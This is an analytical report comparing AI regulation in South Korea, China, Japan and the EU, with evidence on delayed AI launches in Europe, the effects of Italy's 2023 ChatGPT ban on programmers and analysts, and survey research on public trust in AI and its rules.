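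A company that is unsure whether its product is high-impact can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT for a ruling. If it is, the company must have a risk management plan, a way to explain the main criteria behind the system's results, measures to protect users, and a person who supervises the system. As in the EU, the recruitment company from the earlier example would mostly judge its own work, and no official would need to approve the launch.

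### The compute threshold

Article 32 requires developers of powerful models to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. According to Digital Today, these duties apply only to models that took at least 10^26 FLOP to train, use state-of-the-art technology, and pose a risk of broad and serious effects on fundamental rights.

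The compute threshold matches California's and is ten times the EU's, so it also seems too high to cover DeepSeek's leading model. The other conditions can only exempt models above the threshold, such as unremarkable ones, so a dangerous model that took less computing to train would still not be covered.

A bill introduced in August 2026 would address this gap by letting the state designate and manage models that seriously threaten national security or public safety. *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors consider the present law inadequate for such models. As in the EU, officials would have to notice a model in time to designate it, but they could then act.

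### A first year without fines

South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The ministry can fine a company that doesn't tell users about its AI or lacks a required representative in Korea. Cooley (2026) notes that it can also fine a company that defies a corrective order or refuses an inspection. A company that only lacks a risk management plan would therefore seem to get an order first, and a fine only if it ignored the order.

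Even these fines are on hold for at least the first year. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry refused to suspend the duties themselves. But the ministry is deferring most investigations, except in cases of serious social harm such as deaths or human rights violations, according to the US International Trade Administration. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes ministry documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium".

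Korea dealt with unprepared companies differently from the EU, which postponed its high-risk duties. Korea's approach is somewhat better for the public, because careful companies will obey the law anyway and the ministry can still act after a disaster. But it does little about harm that causes no scandal, such as recruitment software that penalizes applicants for having taken parental leave.

Many companies spent the year working out what the law meant. In a January survey of 101 start-ups, reported by the Korean newspaper Electronic Times, only 2% had drawn up a compliance plan and were preparing to follow it. 조 (2026) reports in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the ministry's support desk had received 461 online questions by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about whether a system was high-impact.

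The labeling rules show why companies were confused. The ministry's guidelines let a company mark AI-generated images with either a visible label or an invisible, machine-readable one. If it chooses the invisible label, it must also tell the user at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the image. An unnamed legal professional told 조 that the act itself doesn't distinguish between these methods, and thought the duty should fall on the company that built the model, since it has the technical means to insert an invisible mark.

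A more serious problem could arise if a bank builds its own AI and uses it to reject loan applicants. The bank provides loans to the public, not AI, so it might argue that the act doesn't apply to it and that it need not tell applicants about the software. The lawyer Kang Ji-won raised this example at a seminar in November, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Kang wanted the law to rule out this argument because applicants who don't know about the AI can't challenge its decision, but did not claim that the bank would win. Exempting the bank would be strange, since the act lists loan screening as an example of a high-impact use.

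South Korea's government is trying to clarify the rules without adding many more. Members of the National Assembly proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous four-year term. On November 6 the national AI strategy committee decided that ministries should generally amend existing laws before writing new ones and clarify companies' duties before adding to them. 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*, reports that the government will make an exception and legislate quickly if misuse of AI becomes a real threat to life or basic rights and existing laws can't deal with it. This rule is innovation-led because the government waits until the danger has materialized.

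The ministry is also revising its guidelines on high-impact systems. It hopes to finish in January 2027 but may take until the middle of the year, according to Seoul Shinmun's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). If the grace period ends on schedule, companies could face fines several months before they have the new criteria. The ministry could avoid this by starting the fines a fixed time after it publishes the guidelines. This approach would be safer in South Korea than in the EU because the ministry writes the guidelines itself.

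### The three systems compared

| | China | Japan | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must prove what? | The provider must show that a public service passes the content tests | Companies need not prove safety under the act; officials study harm | The company must classify its own system and document its safeguards |
| When? | Before launch, and again as a companion chatbot grows | After harm | Before the product goes on sale, with checks mostly suspended until 2027 |
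| Against which threshold? | Numerical pass marks for answers and training data | None | Significant effects in a listed area, or 10^26 FLOP plus further conditions |
| Who can stop a release? | The CAC, by not completing the filing | Nobody under the act | The ministry can order a company to stop a violation, but does not approve launches |

China's regulator has by far the strongest power over a launch, but a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks could be released under all three systems. In China, the model would have to give acceptable answers on the 31 listed risks. In Japan, the government could only advise the developer to hold it back. South Korea's act would require the developer to assess and reduce the risk if the model met every condition in Article 32, but it does not specify how much risk is too much.

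## What the rules have done to launches and use of AI

China doesn't publish how long companies wait for approval, but the EU's effect on launches is easier to measure. American companies build most of the leading models sold in Europe, so researchers can compare when a model became available in the US and in the EU. The comparison shows that EU law has held back a minority of releases, usually because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which predates the chatbot boom.

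### How often Europe waits

The most systematic count of delayed and withheld releases is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) published on June 29, 2026. The researchers listed 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each one reached the EU and the UK later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK.

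These rates correspond to about 41 cases in the EU and 27 in the UK, or 68 in total, so a model that was late in both places seems to count twice. GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause of 56 cases. Another nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready, and the remaining three have no clear explanation.

Companies may prefer blaming a regulator to admitting that they lack computing power, so some of the 56 cases attributed to regulation could have had another cause. But even if 20 of them did, regulation would still explain 36 of the 68 cases, just over half.

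Data protection law was the main barrier, especially the rules on training models with personal data. Companies had more difficulty releasing models that handle images, audio or live video than text-only models. Meta had the highest rate of late or missing releases, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. Delays became rarer over time, and there were none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had built up their legal departments and had more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified how the law applies.

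The difference between the EU and the UK is informative because their data protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes the difference to more aggressive enforcement and slower clarification of the rules in the EU. The law article *AI at risk in the EU* also blames how the EU implements the GDPR rather than regulation itself. If they are right, the EU could shorten some delays by answering companies' legal questions sooner, without weakening anyone's rights.

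The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but it was unlikely to find much. The Act's rules for general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of the study period and were not yet enforceable, and the postponed duties for high-risk uses did not apply at all. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

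A count of late releases also misses products that nobody tries to launch in Europe. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes an American entrepreneur who was building an AI tool to assess students and direct their learning, and who planned to stay out of Europe, believing the tool would soon be illegal there. This belief was mostly wrong, since the Act allows such tools if they meet the duties for high-risk systems and bans only the feature that infers students' emotions. But a mistaken belief about the law can keep a product out as effectively as the law itself, and nobody knows how many founders have made the same decision.

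### How long the waits last

GovAI also looked at access to whichever model ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Britain never had to wait for the top-ranked model. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for Claude 3 Opus in Anthropic's web app. European developers could build on the model from the first day, because Anthropic opened its API to them at the same time as in the US.

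The waits have been longer for consumer products. Markeviciute estimates in *Consumer waiting game* that major tech products typically reach the EU three to five months after the US, and in some cases nearly a year later.

| Product | US launch | EU launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora, OpenAI's video generator | December 2024 | Late February 2025 | 2–3 months |
| Apple Intelligence | October 2024 | March–April 2025 | 5–6 months |
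| AI Overviews in Google Search | May 14, 2024 | Late March 2025 | 10 months |
| Anthropic's Claude app | July 11, 2023 | May 14, 2024 | 10 months |

The last row shows that the 71 days were part of a longer wait. When Claude 3 Opus came out on March 4, 2024, Europeans had already been waiting almost eight months for any version of the app. A study that counts each model separately can make one long absence look like several short ones.

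*EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the longest delay was for Meta's chatbot in WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram, which reached the EU 18 months after its American launch. The UK did not always get products sooner than the EU. For example, OpenAI initially withheld Sora from both (Fortune, 2025).

These well-known cases show how long a delay can last. Journalists seldom write about products that arrive on time, so the 11% figure is a better guide to how often delays happen.

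### Caution or protest?

Many European policymakers believe that American companies slow their launches to undermine the new rules, according to the think tank CEPA. The companies reply that they are only being prudent.

The suspicion is most plausible for Meta. In July 2024 it announced that it would hold back its next Llama models, which handle images and sound as well as text, from the EU, and blamed "unpredictable" regulation (AFP's *Meta will delay latest AI in EU over 'unpredictable' regulation* (2024)). That September it drafted an open letter in which more than 50 companies urged the EU to modernize the GDPR and warned that Europeans would otherwise miss out on technology available elsewhere. Because Meta wanted the law changed, it stood to benefit if voters noticed what they were missing.

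But staying out of the EU in protest is expensive, because the company gives up a market of 448 million people. Launching illegally is expensive too. Jackson notes that fines under the AI Act alone can reach 7% of worldwide turnover. The pattern of delays also fits legal caution better than protest, though Meta may well have had both motives. A protesting company would have no obvious reason to hold back image and voice models more often than text models, or to give European programmers a model it kept from the public.

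The companies have also blamed different laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta cited the GDPR, OpenAI the AI Act, and Apple the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires Apple to make some features work with rivals' products. OpenAI's case concerned a ChatGPT voice mode that might recognize emotions, a use the AI Act bans at work and in schools. OpenAI released the voice mode in the EU in the autumn of 2024, before the ban took effect. Apple's delay had little to do with the dangers of AI, so it would be misleading to count it as an effect of AI regulation.

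### What changed during the wait

A delay harms users only if they lose more by waiting than they gain from what the company or the regulator does in the meantime. Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, accepted a wait of "one, two months, half a year" to be sure that new products do people good. The consumer organization BEUC went further and argued that consumers miss nothing when a company holds back a product because it can't guarantee that the product complies with the law, since such a product is not yet safe to release.

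X, Google and Meta each changed their AI plans after Ireland's Data Protection Commission intervened. X agreed to permanently stop using EU users' public posts to train its model Grok after the commission took it to court. Google postponed its chatbot Bard when the commission raised concerns, and later agreed to better transparency and user protections, according to CEPA. Meta had sent Europeans more than two billion notifications that it would train its AI on their public posts unless they filled in an objection form. It paused the plan when the commission said that this violated the GDPR.

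People who didn't want their posts in a training set clearly gained from the delays, but the benefit to everyone else is harder to see. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) questions the assumption that a trained model exposes personal data about as much as publishing the data would. It also notes that differential privacy, a common technical protection, can cut a model's accuracy by ten percentage points or more when developers apply it strictly. If models leak little, the delays prevented fewer leaks than regulators feared would occur.

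The waits still had a purpose, since the right to refuse does not depend on a leak. Kleanthi Sardeli, a lawyer at the privacy group noyb, told Euronews that people generally don't expect companies to train AI on their public posts. But refusals have a downside for other users. The companies behind Meta's letter warned that models trained without European data would understand European languages and culture less well.

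BEUC's argument is also too broad, because a product can break a competition law without endangering anyone, and a rule can delay a product that protects people. According to Taylor Wessing, a Meta executive complained in 2024 that European regulation sometimes slows the launch of the company's safety tools.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT provides some evidence of what people could have done with a missing product, which launch dates don't show. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023. It saw no legal basis for OpenAI's mass collection of personal data for training. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

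Because the ban was sudden and affected only one country, economists could use it as a natural experiment. They measured the change in Italian programmers' output, then subtracted the change among programmers in similar countries. For example, if Italian output fell by 5% while French output rose by 2%, the estimated effect of the ban would be a fall of about 7%. This assumes that output in both countries would have changed by the same percentage without the ban. The data came from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, with a record of when each public change was made.

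| | First version (2023) | Second version (2024) | Longer study (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Countries compared with Italy | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Time studied | A few working days before and after the ban began | Four working days before and four after | Eight weeks before, the four-week ban, four weeks after |
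| Main result | Software releases fell by about 50% for two days | No significant change overall | Output fell by 6.4% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that programmers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. This figure covers only releases, the finished versions of a program that others can download, by programmers who listed an employer or other organization. On an ordinary day about 2.4% of these programmers published a release, and the ban lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their work did not change significantly, and the fall in releases disappeared after two days.

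The economists then replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which found no significant effect on overall output. Its estimate is compatible with anything from a 4% fall to a 9% rise in the share of programmers who produced something on a given day. But programmers became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or a request). Those with newer accounts, whom the economists treated as less experienced, became roughly 10% more likely to be active in the first two days. One possible reason is that the ChatGPT of 2023 often gave wrong answers about code, which beginners struggled to recognize.

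A longer study, *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025), found instead that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output by 6.4% and their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When access returned, they reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more. Beginners' output depended on ChatGPT the most, the opposite of what the shorter study implies.

Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to see the effect, because programmers write, test and revise over weeks. This is persuasive, but over a longer period other differences between countries, such as public holidays, are more likely to distort the comparison. The 6.4% figure is probably the better guide to the effect of a lasting restriction, though it may be far too low for a ban today, when programmers hand whole tasks to AI. The disagreement about beginners remains unresolved.

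Italians could also easily get around the ban with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. Google searches for VPNs jumped in Italy on the first working day of the ban. Over the week they were about 21 points above the expected level, on a scale where the busiest day scores 100. Use of hard-to-detect entry points to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by about 9%. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reported a 400% rise in Italian VPN traffic, but that figure came from a company that sells VPNs.

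Many employers forbid such tools on work computers, and GitHub's own coding assistant remained legal throughout. The studies therefore measure the effect of a ban on one product that some people could evade. Losing all AI tools would presumably have harmed programmers more.

The ban also affected financial analysts. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts who covered the same companies. The Italian analysts used AI less during the ban and issued fewer profit forecasts. An earlier working paper by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, also found a wider gap between the buying and selling prices of Italian shares, a sign that investors had less information.

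The same working paper reported that shares of Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% during the ban, according to a summary by the investment firm Mirova, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*. Lost work can't explain a gap that large. A company that made no profit for four weeks would lose one-thirteenth of a year's profit, or about 0.5% of its value if its shares were worth 15 years' profit. Investors may have feared a much longer ban or further restrictions, or something else may have hurt these companies in the same weeks.

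None of these studies measured what the ban protected, so they can't show whether it was worthwhile. They do allow a rough breakeven calculation. Suppose Italy has 400,000 programmers who each produce €60,000 of value a year, and the ban lowered this by 6.4% for four weeks. The loss is about €295 per programmer, or €118 million in total, which comes to €2 for each of Italy's 59 million people. Counting only that loss, the ban was justified if OpenAI's response was worth more than €2 to the average Italian. The breakeven figure would be higher if it included students, translators and other users, who also lost a tool for a month. But any improvement in privacy may have lasted for years, which makes it more likely that the benefits exceeded the losses.

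### What small companies say they lost

The trade association ACT | The App Association puts the cost of delay far higher, based on a survey of more than 1,000 small technology companies in the EU, the UK and the US. It says the average European or British company loses between $109,000 and $375,000 a year because AI models and its own products arrive late.

Most of that sum consists of savings the companies supposedly missed. The association started from median operating costs of $1.75 million a year and multiplied them by four shares:

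- 85% of companies save money with AI
- 60% face delays
- 50% of the savings depend on the delayed models
- 70% of the loss remains after workarounds

The product is about 18%, so the association counts 18% of operating costs as lost savings, or $78,000 for a three-month delay. But it never multiplies by the share of costs that AI saves, which had a median of 8.9% in Europe in its own survey. Doing so reduces the loss to about $7,000, and the loss from a full-year delay from $313,000 to $28,000.

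The rest is lost revenue. The association assumed that companies that lost clients lost 5–10% of their revenue, and it applied this to 29% of all companies. But the 29% seems to be a share of only those developers whose launches regulation had delayed, who made up 58% of developers. Correcting for this lowers the lost revenue from $31,000–$62,000 to about $18,000–$36,000. With both corrections, the total is roughly $25,000 to $64,000 a year, less than a quarter of the published figures.

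Even the corrected range is weak evidence. It relies on respondents' own views of what delayed them, and an association that campaigns against up-front rules commissioned the survey. The upper end is based on the assumption that companies wait a whole year for models, but few known delays have been close to that long.

In the survey, 58% of developers in Europe and 44% in the US said that regulation had delayed their launches, so some of the European delays would probably have happened under lighter rules too. Six in ten European companies also reported delayed access to frontier models. This is compatible with GovAI's figure of 11% of releases, because a company could answer yes after a delay to just one model.

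### Regulation, capital and language

Small American companies seem to use AI more than small companies in the EU and the UK. In the survey by ACT | The App Association, 62% of the American companies actively used it, compared with 50% of those in the EU and the UK. Among the companies that used AI, 45% of the American ones had fully built it into their work, compared with 32% of the European ones. Regulation is only one possible cause of these gaps.

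Europe was behind in AI before the AI Act existed. A Google report that Jackson summarizes found that only 34% of EU businesses in 2022 used cloud computing, which most AI services run on. That year, Europe filed 2% of the world's AI patents, compared with 61% for China and 21% for the US. Google blamed the number and complexity of EU digital laws, more than 100 since 2019.

Access to capital is another explanation. CFG's *AI preparedness*, a set of policy proposals for Europe, lists a unified EU capital market first among its urgent measures, because European companies are at a structural disadvantage in raising the money that frontier AI requires. Language also matters, since a company selling across the EU has to support many languages, while an American company can reach its whole home market in English.

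Comparing the EU with the UK would separate some of these causes, because the UK has similar data protection law but no AI Act, and it shares a language with the US. The survey's published results can't be used for this because they combine British and EU companies. Researchers could also use Google's gradual launch of AI Overviews, which had reached only eight EU countries by April 2025. They could compare businesses in those countries with businesses in countries still waiting under the same EU laws, which would show the effect of access, whatever caused the delay.

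There is less evidence about the harm the rules have prevented than about the launches they have delayed, because a data leak that never happened leaves no record. This makes it easy to overestimate the net drawbacks of precaution, though people can also underestimate them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British policy, warns that strict national rules on frontier AI might deny people its benefits without much reducing a global risk. National rules can do more for privacy, because a regulator can protect its residents' data from companies that want to do business in its country.

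European lawmakers seem to have accepted part of the criticism. In the summer of 2026, Parliament was considering changes to make data rules more workable for AI developers (Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*). John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, wants policymakers to consider delays when they design and apply AI rules. A regulator could meet this modest request by publishing how long each of its investigations delayed a launch and what the company changed as a result.

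### Launches that Washington interrupted

By mid-2026 the US government was also interrupting access to AI models. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 for 18 days in June, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small preview for at least 12 days at the government's request. GovAI concludes that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation.

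These interruptions were shorter than most of the European delays, but they affected users everywhere. If a model has 100 million users, 15 million of them in the EU, an 18-day worldwide withdrawal results in 1.8 billion user-days of lost access. A 71-day delay in the EU alone results in about 1.1 billion. A withdrawal also disrupts businesses more per day than a late launch does, because it takes away a tool they have already built into their work.

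GovAI's method measures how far Europe lags behind the US, so it would not count either American intervention as a European delay, because Americans lost access too. It would also miss a launch that a company postponed everywhere to satisfy the EU.

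## What the rules have done to public trust

Supporters of strict AI rules often argue that the rules speed up adoption in the long run, because people trust regulated products more and so use them more. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that the European Commission considers trust central to making the EU a world-class hub for AI. If the supporters are right, Europe might eventually recover some of what it loses through late launches. So far there is little evidence that they are, and surveys often confuse the matter by using "trust" to mean several different things.

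### Four things that surveys mix

People can use a chatbot every day and trust its answers while distrusting both the company that built it and the officials who supervise it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February. Of US adults, 49% said they used chatbots, up from 33% in 2024, although the wording of the question had changed. Meanwhile, the share with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. About six in ten also lacked confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

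Trust in AI systems has followed a similar pattern. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, funded by the consultancy KPMG, surveyed people in 17 countries in 2022 and again in 2024. The share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%, while the share of employees who used it at work rose from 54% to 67%.

Researchers also define trust differently. Gillespie and colleagues treat willingness to rely on an AI system's output, or to share personal information with it, as trust. *From tools to thieves* (2025), an American study, treats nearly identical answers as a measure of willingness to adopt AI. It uses "trust" to mean the belief that AI is accurate, beneficial and safe.

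People who trust AI more also use it more. The correlation in the Melbourne study is 0.48, so differences in trust account for about 23% of the differences in use. But even if the link existed entirely because trust increases use, a law that raised trust by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) would raise use by only about a twentieth of a standard deviation.

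### When more trust is a good thing

More trust in an AI system is good only if the system is trustworthy. Suppose patients ask each of two medicine chatbots a million questions a month. The unfiltered one gives 2,000 dangerous answers and the filtered one gives 200. If both carry the same safety seal, and the seal raises their use by 10%, patients get 220 more dangerous answers a month. If only the filtered chatbot has the seal, and it attracts 100,000 questions that would have gone to the other, patients get 180 fewer.

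*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labels, recommends that users' trust match a system's actual trustworthiness. Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, likewise consider discerning users vital to effective regulation. Many users are not very discerning. In the Melbourne study, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and over half had made mistakes at work because of AI. A campaign that only increased these employees' trust in AI could do harm.

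### What people want from AI rules

The best evidence on which rules the public prefers comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. Each person compared nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Three features of the proposals varied at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

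| What varied | More popular option | Less popular option | Gap in how often people chose them | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | People's safety against AI harms | Technological innovation in AI | 12 points | In China the gap was too small to rule out chance |
| Who develops the rules | Government authorities | Technology firms | About 3 points | Brazil slightly preferred firms; India and South Africa had no clear preference |
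| Level | International | National | About 3 points | China preferred national rules; the US had no clear preference |

The 12-point gap understates the preference for safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose. When the purposes differed, people chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time and the innovation proposal about 40%. The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, and among people who thought AI risky or unpredictable. Left-wing and right-wing respondents gave similar answers.

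Many respondents probably didn't think hard about their choices. The sample picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time, so a proposal's position mattered almost as much as its purpose. About 39% failed a demanding attention check. Neither problem undermines the main result, since the order was random and respondents who passed the check favored safety slightly more.

A bigger limitation is that respondents were not asked to accept any drawbacks of the safety proposals, such as a later launch or a higher price. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey in which Americans wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go. People may also want both safety and innovation if they don't have to choose. The Brussels Times' *Deepfakes, sovereignty and generative tools* reports that in a 2026 EU survey,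 93% of Belgians wanted the EU to work on cybersecurity and protection from online threats and 66% wanted it to accelerate the development and use of AI, so at least 59% wanted both.

The proposals also did not specify who must prove what, or when. Someone who chose safety might be satisfied with California's disclosure law or might want a government license for every model. So the study shows that the public puts safety first, which is a problem for a government that promises only innovation, but it does not show that the public supports strong precaution.

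Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to trust rules that match these preferences. This is plausible, but their experiment measured preferences and did not test whether people trust or use AI more when they get the rules they prefer.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) uses a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults to examine how trust relates to support for softer and stronger rules on AI. The softer measures were campaigns and regulation to slow AI development. The stronger ones were bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in each attitude, holding the others constant.

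| Attitude | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | No clear effect |
| Trust in AI systems | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk matters far more than any kind of trust. The figures for trust in government are also less reliable than they look, because two of the three questions behind them were about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. Using only the question about trust itself lowers both figures to 0.08. Before any adjustment for other attitudes, people who trusted governments were less keen on slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28) and on bans (−0.20), because they also tended to trust companies and AI. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant link between trust in government and general support for regulation.

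These are correlations, so they can't show what would happen if attitudes changed. But if people want rules because they fear AI, a law that made AI safer and calmed the public could gradually lose support.

### Seals and labels

In surveys, most people say that regulation would make them trust AI more. In the Melbourne study, 84% said they would be more willing to trust an AI system if laws or policies governed its responsible use, and 74% if an independent third party vouched for it. *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023) reports that Europeans ranked national laws among the most important ways to increase trust. But people often predict their own reactions poorly, so experiments are better evidence.

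The experiments have mostly found small effects or none. In a 2023 online experiment in Belgium, Kleizen and colleagues gave people information about ethical AI. The information had little effect on their trust in government AI projects or support for them, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Their existing views on privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better.

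Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI and asked them about AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgments of three specific scenarios. This is weak evidence that the word has no effect on such judgments, because with about 239 people per group, the study would probably have missed any effect much smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. The word did make the technology seem easier to use and more benevolent, as if it were a well-meaning person. That kind of trust is worrying because the word gave no information about how well the car drives.

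*Bridging the Communication Gap* cites one study in which certification labels raised trust in AI and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, with a different result. One proposed explanation is that labels help most when a system seems moderately trustworthy, because people have already made up their minds about systems that seem very trustworthy or very untrustworthy.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) asks in its subtitle whether mathematical proof that investment-advice software meets its specification is "irrelevant for subjective end-user trust, yet decisive for investment behavior". If so, surveys about trust could miss an effect on use. The paper also reviews research on trust seals for online shops. The seals had no effect in a 2008 study but increased trust in later ones, perhaps because shoppers needed time to learn what they meant.

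No published experiment seems to have told people that a chatbot complied with the EU AI Act, or had passed a government's tests, and then measured how much they used it. A company could easily run one by showing a notice that says so to a random half of its new users. It would need about 1,600 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation, and a company with a popular chatbot could recruit that many within hours.

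### Why comparing countries doesn't settle it

The Melbourne study is the largest international survey of trust in AI, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the end of 2024. Gillespie and colleagues used scales from 1 to 7 to measure how much people trusted AI and whether they thought current laws and safeguards were enough to make it safe.

| Country | AI rules at the time | Trust in AI | Current safeguards adequate |
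|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | No general AI law | 5.3 | 5.2 |
| India | No general AI law | 5.2 | 5.3 |
| China | Safety assessment before a public chatbot's launch | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Spain | EU AI Act, with no duties applying yet | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| UK | Existing regulators | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| US | Few federal rules | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Germany | EU AI Act, with no duties applying yet | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| Japan | Voluntary guidelines | 3.5 | 3.5 |
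| Finland | EU AI Act, with no duties applying yet | 3.2 | 3.3 |

Trust was high in China, which checks chatbots before launch, and just as high in India and Nigeria, which had no general AI law. Finland and Spain are at opposite ends of the EU's range for trust, although the same AI Act covers both. Something other than the rules must explain most of these differences. Income is one possible explanation, since 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones.

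Some of the gap may come from how people answer surveys and who takes them. Lundgren and Tallberg noticed that Chinese respondents rated every proposal higher than people elsewhere did, probably because they use rating scales differently. Online surveys in poorer countries also reach mostly educated people. In the Melbourne study, 82% of Egyptian respondents had a university degree. But Gillespie and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age and education.

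The researchers also built a statistical model of what predicts trust in AI. The strongest factor was "institutional", with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. This factor combines the belief that current laws are adequate with confidence in universities, hospitals, governments and companies to use AI well, so its coefficient doesn't show that laws create trust. Trust in AI could also shape views of the law, because a person who already trusts AI will probably think the existing laws are good enough. The researchers warn against inferring causes from the data.

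Most respondents (83%) did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country. A law can't reassure people who have never heard of it, but it can still build trust indirectly by making products safer.

Surveys about regulators have a similar problem. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries. In the median country, 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the US and 27% trusted China, according to dev.ua, a news site that summarized the figures. These answers may reflect opinions of the three powers more than of their AI rules, so the EU's lead may not show support for its stricter approach. People who liked the EU in general were more likely to trust it on AI, and the same was true of the US and China, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. Party politics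 has a similar effect in the US, where by 2026 Democrats had become more skeptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal since 2024.

### Before and after the AI Act

Comparing changes over time avoids some of these problems, because the way people in each country answer surveys stays roughly constant. The AI Act became law between the 2022 and 2024 waves of the Melbourne study. Of the countries in both waves, five are in the EU (Estonia, Finland, France, Germany and the Netherlands) and eight are advanced economies outside it. The table shows the average change in each group, calculated from the study's national scores.

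| Change from 2022 to 2024 | Five EU countries | Eight other advanced economies |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to rely on AI (1–7) | −0.30 | −0.31 |
| Belief that current rules are adequate (1–7) | −0.12 | −0.06 |
| Worry about AI (1–5) | +0.44 | +0.31 |

Passing the Act apparently had little effect on public trust. Worry rose slightly more in the EU than elsewhere, but the comparison covers so few countries that the difference could easily be due to chance. It also doesn't measure the effect of enforcement, because none of the Act's duties applied at the time.

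A later EU survey, the Eurobarometer of February and March 2026, is more encouraging. HTN's *European survey reveals 40 percent using generative AI tools at least weekly* reports that 51% of Europeans thought the EU protected their digital rights well, up from 44% a year earlier. The Act's first bans and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply during 2025, so they may have helped. But the question covered digital rights in general, and without figures from a similar country outside the EU, nobody can tell how much of the rise is due to AI rules.

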